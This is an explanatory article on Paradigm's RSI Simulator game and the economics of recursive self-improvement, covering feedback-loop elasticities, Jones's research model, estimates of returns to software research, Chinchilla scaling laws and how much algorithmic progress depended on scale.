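# Paradigm's RSI Simulator and the Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement

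## What Paradigm released, and the terms needed to follow it

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the process of AI systems helping to make better AI systems. AI companies already use their own models to write code and help with research. Better models could speed up this research, which could in turn produce still better models. How far this can go is partly an economic question, because research also needs people, computing power and data, which can remain scarce even as models improve. On 11 August 2026 the investment firm Paradigm released RSI Simulator, a web game about this question, along with an "explorer", an interactive tool for examining the economic models behind the game.

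In their release post, Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*, Justin Wang and Dan Robinson describe the game as a demonstration of the economics of AI research and development (R&D). They hope the two tools will make the dynamics of recursive self-improvement (RSI) more intuitive. They took the underlying models from published research, but they chose the game's parameters for teaching and do not claim predictive accuracy.

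Paradigm, founded in 2018, describes itself on its site as a technology investment firm with interests in crypto, AI and robotics, and counts more than 130 investments. It started with crypto, so it is not the most obvious publisher of an RSI simulator. Most of the posts in its writing index are about blockchains, prediction markets and financial regulation, and its third fund, of $850 million, focused on early-stage crypto projects. *Announcing Our Fourth Fund* (2026), a post from July, put the new fund at $1.2 billion and named AI and robotics alongside crypto, with the AI developer Nous Research among the firm's holdings. Paradigm therefore gains if AI does well, although the main economic models come from outside the firm.

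Before joining Paradigm as a research partner, Wang worked at OpenAI on EVMbench, a joint project of the two companies that tests how well AI agents find, repair and exploit security holes in software. In the note Paradigm published when he joined, he named RSI as one of the things he most wanted to understand in the near term.

### What the player does

The player starts an AI laboratory from scratch and tries to build an artificial superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability. To do this, the player invests labor, compute (computing power) and data in R&D until the laboratory reaches "self-sustaining acceleration", which is defined precisely below. In issue 469 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2026) calls the game hard and mentions choices such as how to balance researchers against compute, and how and when to license data.

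Paradigm also features the game among its public challenges, which have scores and leaderboards. The goal there is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) as early as possible. AGI usually means a system about as able as a person across most kinds of mental work, which is a lower bar than the superintelligence described in the release post. Success is measured by time, so a player who reaches AGI sooner with a small laboratory does better than one who builds an enormous laboratory but takes longer.

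Few people seem to have played RSI Simulator. On 24 August 2026 the challenge page showed 281 players and 771 runs, a little under three runs each. The numbers were the same on 8 October, so either people had stopped playing or the page had stopped updating. Another challenge on the page, to write the most persuasive 140-character description of a pen, had drawn 453 players and 14,106 runs, about 31 each. Automation may explain part of the gap. Paradigm's *API*, a guide to entering the challenges by program, gives submission addresses for eleven of them, so that a player's AI agent can compete unattended. It gives none for RSI Simulator, which people probably have to play by hand. With so few runs, the game's leaderboard would be weak evidence about which strategies work best even inside the game.

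The same page carries a second Paradigm game on a neighbouring subject: Pace, a multiplayer game about the dynamics of an AI race.

### The explorer and the game

The explorer displays all the models from the paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and lets users interact with them to see how the course of AI progress could depend on the parameters. Someone who doubts an assumption, such as how much a better model helps researchers, can use the explorer to see what depends on it.

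In the game Wang and Robinson have already chosen the parameters, and the player decides what to spend and when. The game also needs a model that runs forward in time, whereas much of the paper concerns the conditions under which progress would speed up. To build it, Paradigm combined ideas from the paper with four other lines of research:

- Compute-optimal training, the study of how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training data.
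- R&D-based models of growth, in which researchers produce new ideas and the existing stock of ideas makes the next one easier or harder to find.
- Scale-dependent algorithmic progress, the finding that better training methods have brought larger gains to big training runs than to small ones.
- Weak links in automation, the principle that one scarce input can hold back the whole of an output, however plentiful the other inputs are.

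The release post names these ingredients but does not give the equations that connect them. A formula from the paper therefore applies to the explorer. It also explains an idea that the game's designers drew on, but it is not a rule of the game.

### The paper behind both

Nine economists from the Elasticity Institute, a recently formed research group, wrote the paper. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, which assesses the risks of frontier AI development and gave the project money and administrative help. His co-authors hold posts at Stanford, Virginia, Carnegie Mellon, Columbia, MIT, Yale, METR and the research group Epoch AI. Cunningham and one co-author, Basil Halperin, were among those who gave Paradigm feedback on its release, so they had a chance to object before the game became public.

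The first version of the paper appeared in July 2026, before Paradigm released the game in August. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill introduced it on 22 July in a note for METR, where they explain that the organisation wants to know how capable AI systems will become, and so whether to expect progress to speed up. A later version is dated 15 September, five weeks after the game's release, so anything new in it could not have shaped the game.

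*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts with a very simple model of how research produces better algorithms, then adds complications one at a time. In the later models, AI systems work alongside human researchers, compute and data can become bottlenecks, abilities useful for AI research can diverge from those useful in the wider economy, and revenue from AI pays for more chips. Each model is drawn as a graph with arrows from inputs to outputs, and a number on each arrow gives its strength. The rest of the paper reviews existing measurements of those numbers, lists data the authors would like AI companies to publish, and attempts a rough calibration, which puts today's feedback below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

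### Four terms that people confuse

Writers disagree about what RSI means. Cunningham (2026) reviewed 28 publications from 1965 to 2026 in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found that nobody had reused most of the terms coined in this area. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that caught on, but writers use it in several senses. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, according to METR's note. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in a 2026 essay for the AI company Anthropic, reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and say that no such system exists yet. Clark has since proposed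 two labels as a compromise, with "maximalist" RSI for a system that autonomously builds its successor and "prosaic" RSI for a compounding speedup in the laboratories' productivity.

If a laboratory's engineers write code twice as fast with a model's help and use the time saved to build a better model, the laboratory is engaged in RSI by Karpathy's standard but far from it by Favaro and Clark's. Two people can therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun while agreeing on every fact about the laboratory. Paradigm uses the term broadly. Its release post applies it to the way AI accelerates AI research, without requiring autonomy. That broad sense suits a game in which the player employs human researchers and AI helps them more over time.

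Cunningham and colleagues decided that the term was past saving for technical purposes and defined three narrower ones.

The first is R&D automatability. A field of research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A field may be automatable before AI is allowed to do the work. For example, if a country requires a qualified human to approve each experiment, a laboratory there could have agents that match its scientists in every respect and still employ the scientists. Other authors use different thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, in milestones proposed in 2026, uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can only just keep a sector running without people, and "supremacy" for the point at which removing the people would raise productivity. Automatability seems to fall between the two. Tom Davidson and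 Tom Houlden set a much higher threshold in 2025, which requires AI to replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed.

Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when AI systems can keep progress accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labor and training compute. Suppose a laboratory stops hiring and buys no more chips. If its algorithms still improve by 20 percent in the first year, 25 percent in the second and 31 percent in the third, the laboratory meets the definition. If the figures are 20, 15 and 11 percent, its models may still help its researchers a great deal, but not enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of the work.

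Holding the inputs fixed matters because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A laboratory that multiplies its chips every year should improve quickly with or without help from its models, so the rapid progress of real AI systems alone is not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

Acceleration and automatability can each occur without the other. A fully automated laboratory slows down if each discovery is sufficiently harder to make than the last. A laboratory that still depends on people can accelerate if each new model makes its fixed staff sufficiently more productive. I.J. Good, the British mathematician with whom much of this literature begins, overlooked this distinction in 1965. He wrote that once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham and colleagues object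 to the word "unquestionably" because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could stop the process at any point. Good's argument needs a further premise, and the philosopher David Chalmers supplied one in 2010. His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether the thesis is true, and how strong the effect is, seem to be empirical questions.

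In the strict sense economists use, an intelligence explosion means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Suppose a lab's capabilities double in one year, then again in six months, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

Growth can keep accelerating without capabilities becoming infinite by a definite date. Suppose the growth rate starts at zero and rises steadily by ten percentage points a year, with continuous compounding. Capabilities reach about 148 times their starting level after ten years, and the growth rate never stops rising, but the level is finite on every date. Cunningham notes that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones drew the same distinction for whole economies. In their "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without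 bound but stay finite at every moment, while in "Type II", output becomes infinite by a definite date.

No physical system reaches infinity, so the strict term describes how a set of equations behaves. A model that produces an explosion omits whatever would eventually stop it. Many authors use the phrase more loosely, for very fast progress driven by AI. For instance, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote in 2025 about a "software intelligence explosion" in which better software alone produces several years of progress in one year. The "narrow" intelligence explosion in Paradigm's release post is also best read loosely, as rapid improvement in abilities specific to AI research.

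### Elasticity

Much of the argument about these terms is about how strongly one quantity responds to another. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs unchanged.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, who make 50 useful discoveries a year. It hires one more researcher, a 1% increase, and discoveries rise to 50.25, a 0.5% increase. The elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is the second percentage divided by the first, or 0.5. If it stays at 0.5 as the laboratory grows, 200 researchers will make about 71 discoveries a year and 400 will make 100, so doubling discoveries takes four times the staff. Doubling the staff would double discoveries if the elasticity were 1 and quadruple them if it were 2.

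The elasticity of an output Y with respect to an input X is ∂log Y / ∂log X, the slope of the curve when both axes are logarithmic. For a power function Y = X^a, the slope equals the exponent a everywhere. In the invented laboratory, discoveries equal 5 × (researchers)^0.5, so the elasticity is 0.5.

In practice, elasticity can change as a laboratory grows. Suppose the laboratory now has 200 researchers, all waiting for time on the same chips. Doubling the staff again might raise discoveries by only 10 percent, an average elasticity of about 0.14 over that range. An elasticity measured when the laboratory was small would badly mislead anyone planning for a large one.

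Percentages make researchers, chips and data comparable, even though they are measured in different units. They also let us state Chalmers's thesis numerically. On a natural reading, he claimed that the elasticity of design ability with respect to intelligence is 1. Paradigm identifies a closely related elasticity, that of the rate of discovery with respect to the capabilities of current models, as the critical number for RSI. This elasticity depends on the other inputs to research and may change over time.

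## How better models speed up research: the central feedback loop

Around 1990, several economists built growth models in which the number of researchers set the pace of technological progress, so doubling the number of researchers would make technology improve twice as fast, year after year. In *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicted this prediction, and he changed the model to fit. His version is the first model in the paper behind Paradigm's explorer and the starting point for much of the other mathematical work on RSI.

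### Jones's model of research

In Jones's model, new ideas come from research labor and from the stock of ideas that already exists:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and Ȧ ("A-dot") is its rate of increase. L is research labor, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. When Cunningham and colleagues apply the model to AI, A becomes algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a laboratory learns to train an equally good model with half the compute, A doubles. A rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2.

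The exponent λ is the elasticity of discovery with respect to labor. Economists usually expect it to be below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. This is called the stepping-on-toes effect.

The other parameter, β, measures how quickly good ideas run out. If β is zero, a constant staff can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, as in the models Jones criticised. If β is above zero, the same staff achieves a smaller percentage improvement as A rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

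Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.6. Once A has doubled, the same researchers improve it at only 66 percent of the old rate, and the laboratory needs 52 percent more researchers to restore that rate. If it expands its staff by 6 percent a year, A eventually grows by 10 percent a year, because 6 divided by 0.6 is 10. If it stops hiring, growth falls towards zero. This is why long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth, which supplies the extra researchers.

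### Adding AI to the research staff

Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capabilities, C, as a second input to research. Better algorithms and more training compute raise capabilities, and more capable models help people find better algorithms. Feedback loops like this are common in technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which run better chip-design software. The argument is therefore about how strong the loop is, not whether it exists.

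The paper's graphs make that strength easy to calculate, because the number on each arrow is an elasticity. A small triangle marks accumulation, where the flow of improvements, Ȧ, adds to the stock, A. In this model two routes lead from A back to Ȧ:

- The self-feedback loop, A → Ȧ, is already in Jones's model. Its elasticity is 1−β.
- The core feedback loop, A → C → Ȧ, runs through AI capabilities.

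To find the strength of a loop, multiply the elasticities along it. If a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises capabilities by 2 percent, and each 1 percent of capabilities raises the rate of discovery by 0.3 percent, the loop as a whole has a strength of 0.6. Both loops operate at once, so their strengths add up to a total elasticity. Writing ε(Y,X) for the elasticity of Y with respect to X, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

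ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

with human labor and training compute held fixed.

The threshold is one because the growth rate is Ȧ divided by A. When A rises by 1 percent, Ȧ has to rise by more than 1 percent for the ratio to increase. If the total is below one, the growth rate falls toward zero as technology improves. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential. If it is above one, each improvement makes the next percentage gain come sooner.

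Suppose the self-feedback elasticity is 0.4, the elasticity of discovery with respect to capabilities is 0.5, and the elasticity of capabilities with respect to efficiency is 1. These invented numbers give a total of 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. A tenfold rise in efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 10^(0.9−1), or about 0.79, a 21 percent cut. If the second elasticity is 0.7 instead, the total is 1.1, and the same tenfold rise increases the growth rate by 26 percent.

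The table extends the illustration to a laboratory whose efficiency initially grows at 50 percent a year, compounded continuously, with all elasticities constant.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in efficiency | Years for the first, second and third tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (no help from AI) | 75% lower | 9.9, 39.6, 157 |
| 0.9 | 21% lower | 5.2, 6.5, 8.2 |
| 1.0 | unchanged | 4.6, 4.6, 4.6 |
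| 1.1 | 26% higher | 4.1, 3.3, 2.6 |

AI greatly speeds up progress at the laboratory at 0.9, which would otherwise be close to a standstill, but that progress is still slowing down. The laboratories at 0.9 and 1.1 look similar at first. Their first tenfold improvements take 5.2 and 4.1 years, respectively, a difference that an outsider with imperfect data could easily miss. By the third tenfold improvement, the laboratory at 0.9 takes three times as long as the one at 1.1.

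At 1.1, the times shrink so quickly that they add up to 20 years, at which point efficiency would be infinite. With constant elasticities, any total above one leads to an explosion in the strict sense. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) traces this to economists' habit of raising A to a constant power. If the equation were Ȧ = A × log A instead, the total elasticity would be 1 + 1/log A, which approaches one but always stays above it, and growth would accelerate forever without an explosion.

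Ord also considers how long each cycle of the loop takes. If building each new generation of models always takes at least, say, three months, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, so an explosion in the strict sense is impossible however large the gain from each generation.

In practice the elasticities may also fall as AI improves, so the condition can hold one year and fail the next.

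### Why full automation is not enough

I.J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines.

Good's premises establish that the core loop exists and has positive strength, but not that its strength exceeds 1 minus the self-feedback elasticity, which is 0.6 in the illustration. With a loop strength of 0.5, each machine still designs a better one, as Good imagined, but the growth rate falls.

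Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, show this with a toy model in which machines do all the research and the hardware never changes. At the start there is one AGI, which writes one research paper a month. After two papers, researchers know how to run an AGI on half the computing power, so the same hardware holds two of them. In the first version of the story, each further doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last:

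- The first doubling needs 2 papers. One AGI writes them in 2 months.
- The second needs 6 papers. Two AGIs write them in 3 months.
- The third needs 18 papers. Four AGIs write them in 4.5 months.

In the first version, progress slows down even though research is fully automated and the workforce keeps doubling. In the second, each doubling of efficiency needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first doubling again takes 2 months, the second takes 1.5 and the third about 1.1, and within the toy model efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more.

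Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the slowing version r is about 0.63, and in the accelerating version it is about 1.71.

In Jones's model, r is λ/β, and Ord's paper derives its connection to the total elasticity. If AI does all the research, research labor (L) is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it (A). Replacing L with "compute × A" in Jones's equation changes the exponent on A from 1−β to 1−β+λ, adding a second loop of strength λ to the self-feedback loop. The new exponent exceeds one exactly when λ is greater than β, or r is greater than 1. A fully automated laboratory therefore accelerates only if ideas run out slowly enough that β is less than λ.

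Progress can be fast even in a fizzle. Eth and Davidson suppose that software is doubling every month when research becomes fully automated, and that r is 0.7. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. They considered this roughly comparable to the overall pace of AI progress at the time. Anyone worried about rapid change therefore has reason to care about automation even if progress never accelerates.

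In Tadepalli's model, some research tasks always require people, but progress can still accelerate if the share of such tasks shrinks quickly enough.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence of diminishing returns to research. They compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that effort was rising while research productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips at the pace of Moore's law came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In their account, technology has kept growing exponentially because societies have kept adding researchers, as Jones's model suggests.

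They estimate β at about 3.1 for the whole American economy if λ is 1, so r is about 0.32. A research workforce that doubled only when technology doubled would grow far too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of the work.

But diminishing returns alone do not rule out acceleration, and chips are an example. Eth and Davidson cite earlier work by Davidson in which computing power per dollar doubled about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, the figure was about five. They warn that both figures may be too high, because manufacturing experience and economies of scale also lowered costs. If the figures are roughly right, though, chip research had an r well above 1 even though it needed ever more people.

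The statistical basis for the American figure is also weaker than it looks. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the data and got a similar central estimate, about 0.25. But research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation was 0.974, and 66 years of data carried about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. It would be strange if research had no effect, but these data don't establish that it does.

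They also estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.8 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimization | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

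Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the solvers' 90 percent range is entirely above 1, and solvers have little to do with modern AI. Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of performance and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only a single figure for the average speed of progress, and they measured effort by counting paper authors.

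The estimate of r also depends on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. The fuller statistical model gives 0.8, on the other side of the threshold. The simple division works when growth is steady, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced a neural network to evaluate positions.

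The same estimates also give loop strengths. For Stockfish, β is about 0.48 and λ about 0.39, so the self-feedback loop has a strength of about 0.52. If a field with these values were fully automated, and its research workforce grew in proportion to its efficiency, the total elasticity would be 0.52 + 0.39, or 0.91. Progress would slow gently, much as in the illustration with a total of 0.9.

Eth and Davidson estimate that r for AI software as a whole is about 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. They start from the estimates of Erdil and colleagues, giving most weight to computer vision, and adjust them upwards for two reasons. Techniques applied after training multiply the gains from better training, which could double r, and new abilities that efficiency figures miss could plausibly double it again. Both adjustments rest more on judgement than on measurement. Researchers also had more computing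 power each year over the period the data cover, which may have produced some of the progress attributed to their work. Without the adjustments, the evidence for software is consistent with r being either above or below 1.

If r starts above 1, it must eventually fall, because a fixed stock of hardware can only do so much. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden guess that an explosion driven by software would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

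### Cheaper inference as a second source of research labor

In the toy model, AGIs become cheaper to run, and so more numerous, but not more capable. In the core feedback loop, the models become more capable, and the cost of running them has no effect. A real laboratory can benefit from both kinds of improvement, and Cunningham and colleagues combine them in an appendix.

They divide algorithmic efficiency into two stocks. Training efficiency is the A in the earlier models. Inference efficiency measures how much useful work a trained model does per unit of inference compute, the computation used to run it. Effective inference compute is inference efficiency multiplied by the available inference compute. If a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 AI researchers and its engineers halve the computation each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run 2,000.

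This adds a new loop to the graph. Better training algorithms produce more capable models, which find ways to make inference cheaper. Cheaper inference lets the laboratory run more AI researchers, who improve the training algorithms further. In a shorter loop, the additional AI researchers work on making inference even cheaper.

To see how this could tip the total, go back to the illustration with a total of 0.9. Self-feedback contributes 0.4, which leaves a gap of 0.6, and the core loop's 0.5 fills five-sixths of it. The inference loop has to fill the remaining sixth. Suppose that research on inference has the same elasticities as research on training, and let m be the elasticity of both kinds of discovery with respect to effective inference compute. The condition in the paper then becomes

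0.5/0.6 + (0.5 × m)/(0.6 × (0.6 − m)) > 1

for values of m below 0.6. The first term is the core loop and the second is the inference loop. If m is 0.05 the sum is 0.91 and progress slows down. If m is 0.1 the sum is exactly 1, and if m is 0.2 it is 1.25, comfortably in the region of acceleration. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold even if a doubling of its AI workforce raised the rate of discovery by only 15 percent, which is what an m of 0.2 implies.

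Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is currently weak. They cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their performance levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The results suggest that m falls quickly as a laboratory runs more agents, and if it falls to zero, only the core loop is left. But the agents' results come from one run on one task, so they are weak evidence about a laboratory's research as a whole.

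Tadepalli treats the relation between the two loops differently. In standard growth models, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks it cannot. Cheaper inference supplies more labor for the tasks AI can already do, but the remaining tasks then limit overall progress. Greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks, but unless inference also gets cheaper, a fixed amount of compute must be spread across all of them.

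In the long run, the slower of the two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency, limits overall progress, so a strong core loop cannot make up for inference that improves too slowly. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the contributions of the loops add up, but only for given elasticities. Tadepalli's argument is a reason to expect those elasticities to change as one kind of progress gets ahead of the other. Based on recent trends, Tadepalli estimates that capability is improving fast enough for acceleration and that efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold.

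## How compute, data and algorithms produce a more capable model

The core feedback loop includes training, in which a laboratory uses its algorithms to make a new model. The illustrations so far used an assumed number for how much capabilities rise when algorithms improve. That number depends on how much compute and data the laboratory has, because even an excellent algorithm needs chips to run on and text to learn from.

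A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. The loss measures how large the errors are on average. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, so

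training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

With a fixed compute budget, a laboratory can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The compute-optimal split between model size and training text gives the lowest loss.

### The Chinchilla experiments

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most new compute to train larger models. They advised a laboratory with ten times the compute to make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers built ever larger models over the next two years but still trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

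Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division in three ways:

- They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
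- They set nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes with each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to the results of all these runs.

All three methods showed that model size and data should grow about equally, so with ten times the compute, each should be about three times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Kaplan partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters and normally shrinks during a run. Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and took the results for smaller amounts of data partway through, before the rate had shrunk, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Many of the Kaplan team's models were also very small.

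The fitted formula is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two are the avoidable loss. One comes from the limited size of the model and the other from limited training data.

Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, so it mainly lacked data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about the same compute. Its size term is a little higher, at 0.08, but its data term is only 0.16, so its total avoidable loss is 0.25, compared with 0.30 for Gopher.

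Hoffmann and colleagues trained this smaller model and called it Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0 and did better in 51 of them. The comparison was imperfect because the team also switched to a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and had only these two large-scale runs. But Chinchilla also outperformed a model with 530 billion parameters, more than seven times its size.

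Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and this ratio became a rule of thumb. Suppose a laboratory can use 1.2 × 10^24 operations to train a model. With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes 120 × N² = 1.2 × 10^24, so the model should have 100 billion parameters and be trained on 2 trillion tokens. If compute grows a hundredfold, parameters and tokens each grow tenfold, to 1 trillion and 20 trillion. According to the fitted formula, this halves the avoidable loss, from 0.22 to 0.11.

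### What later work revised

The formula does not quite agree with the rule of thumb. For the budget of 1.2 × 10^24 operations, the formula's lowest loss is at about 45 billion parameters and 4.5 trillion tokens, or 100 tokens per parameter. The formula comes from the third method, which favored smaller models at large budgets than the other two did. The published confidence interval for the exponent linking model size to compute was also remarkably narrow, from 0.454 to 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed part of the data and disputed the published confidence intervals. Choosing the rule over the formula makes little practical difference, because the formula's avoidable loss is 0.215 at its own optimum and 0.222 at the rule's.

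A more important revision to the 20-to-1 rule accounts for the compute needed to run the model after training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. In the worked case, a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens would use the same training compute as the model the rule recommends and, by the fitted formula, reach about the same loss. It would need roughly a quarter of the compute to run, so a laboratory using it for research could run about four times as many copies on the same chips.

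Developers therefore deliberately "overtrain" small models. According to *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), frontier models are now overtrained by up to 100 times relative to the Chinchilla standard, which would mean up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. The 2022 Chinchilla result still explains why model size and data have to grow together, but laboratories no longer choose the ratio that way.

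### Effective compute

The Chinchilla formula applies to one set of training methods. To compare models trained with different methods, researchers use effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency (A) multiplied by training compute (T). If A doubles, a laboratory can use its existing chips to train a model that would previously have needed twice as many.

When Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their model, they assume that capabilities depend only on this product. A 1 percent gain in algorithms then raises capabilities as much as a 1 percent gain in compute. This assumption is convenient because the effect of compute on capabilities is much easier to measure than the effect of algorithms. Researchers usually cannot observe A, so they estimate it as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain, much as economists estimate productivity.

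The product depends on the strong assumption that a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho illustrates this with a graph of capability against compute, on which each innovation shifts the line left without changing its slope. If some innovations make the line steeper, their value depends on how much compute the laboratory has.

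How compute and algorithms combine matters for self-sustaining acceleration, where training compute stays fixed. If capability depends simply on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, better algorithms can make up for any shortage of chips. But if the best algorithms pay off only in large training runs, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips may not benefit much from finding them.

### How much past progress depended on scale

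Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithms for pretraining language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations were responsible.

They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time and measure how much compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They tested the main improvements to a small transformer, the design behind most current language models, including its optimizer and its way of encoding word order. Most changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the move to the transformer itself, these improvements made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the older design that the transformer replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so combining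 gains measured individually exaggerates their joint effect. Even with generous allowances for better data and other improvements they did not test, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the transformer's avoidable loss by about 19 percent and the LSTM's by about 14 percent. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, so the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Adding compute reduced an early transformer's loss at nearly the same rate as a modern one's, which suggests that later improvements to the transformer help small and large models about equally.

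Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. The Chinchilla correction depends on scale because Kaplan's advice became more lopsided, and so wasted more compute, as budgets grew. The transformer and Chinchilla changes, which both depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the gain in logarithmic terms.

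Algorithms can therefore appear to improve continuously even when nobody discovers a better one. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept the same modern design for several years and multiplied their compute every year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63 percent a year, because the modern design gains more from added compute than an LSTM does. The same models would show no algorithmic progress when measured against a standard transformer.

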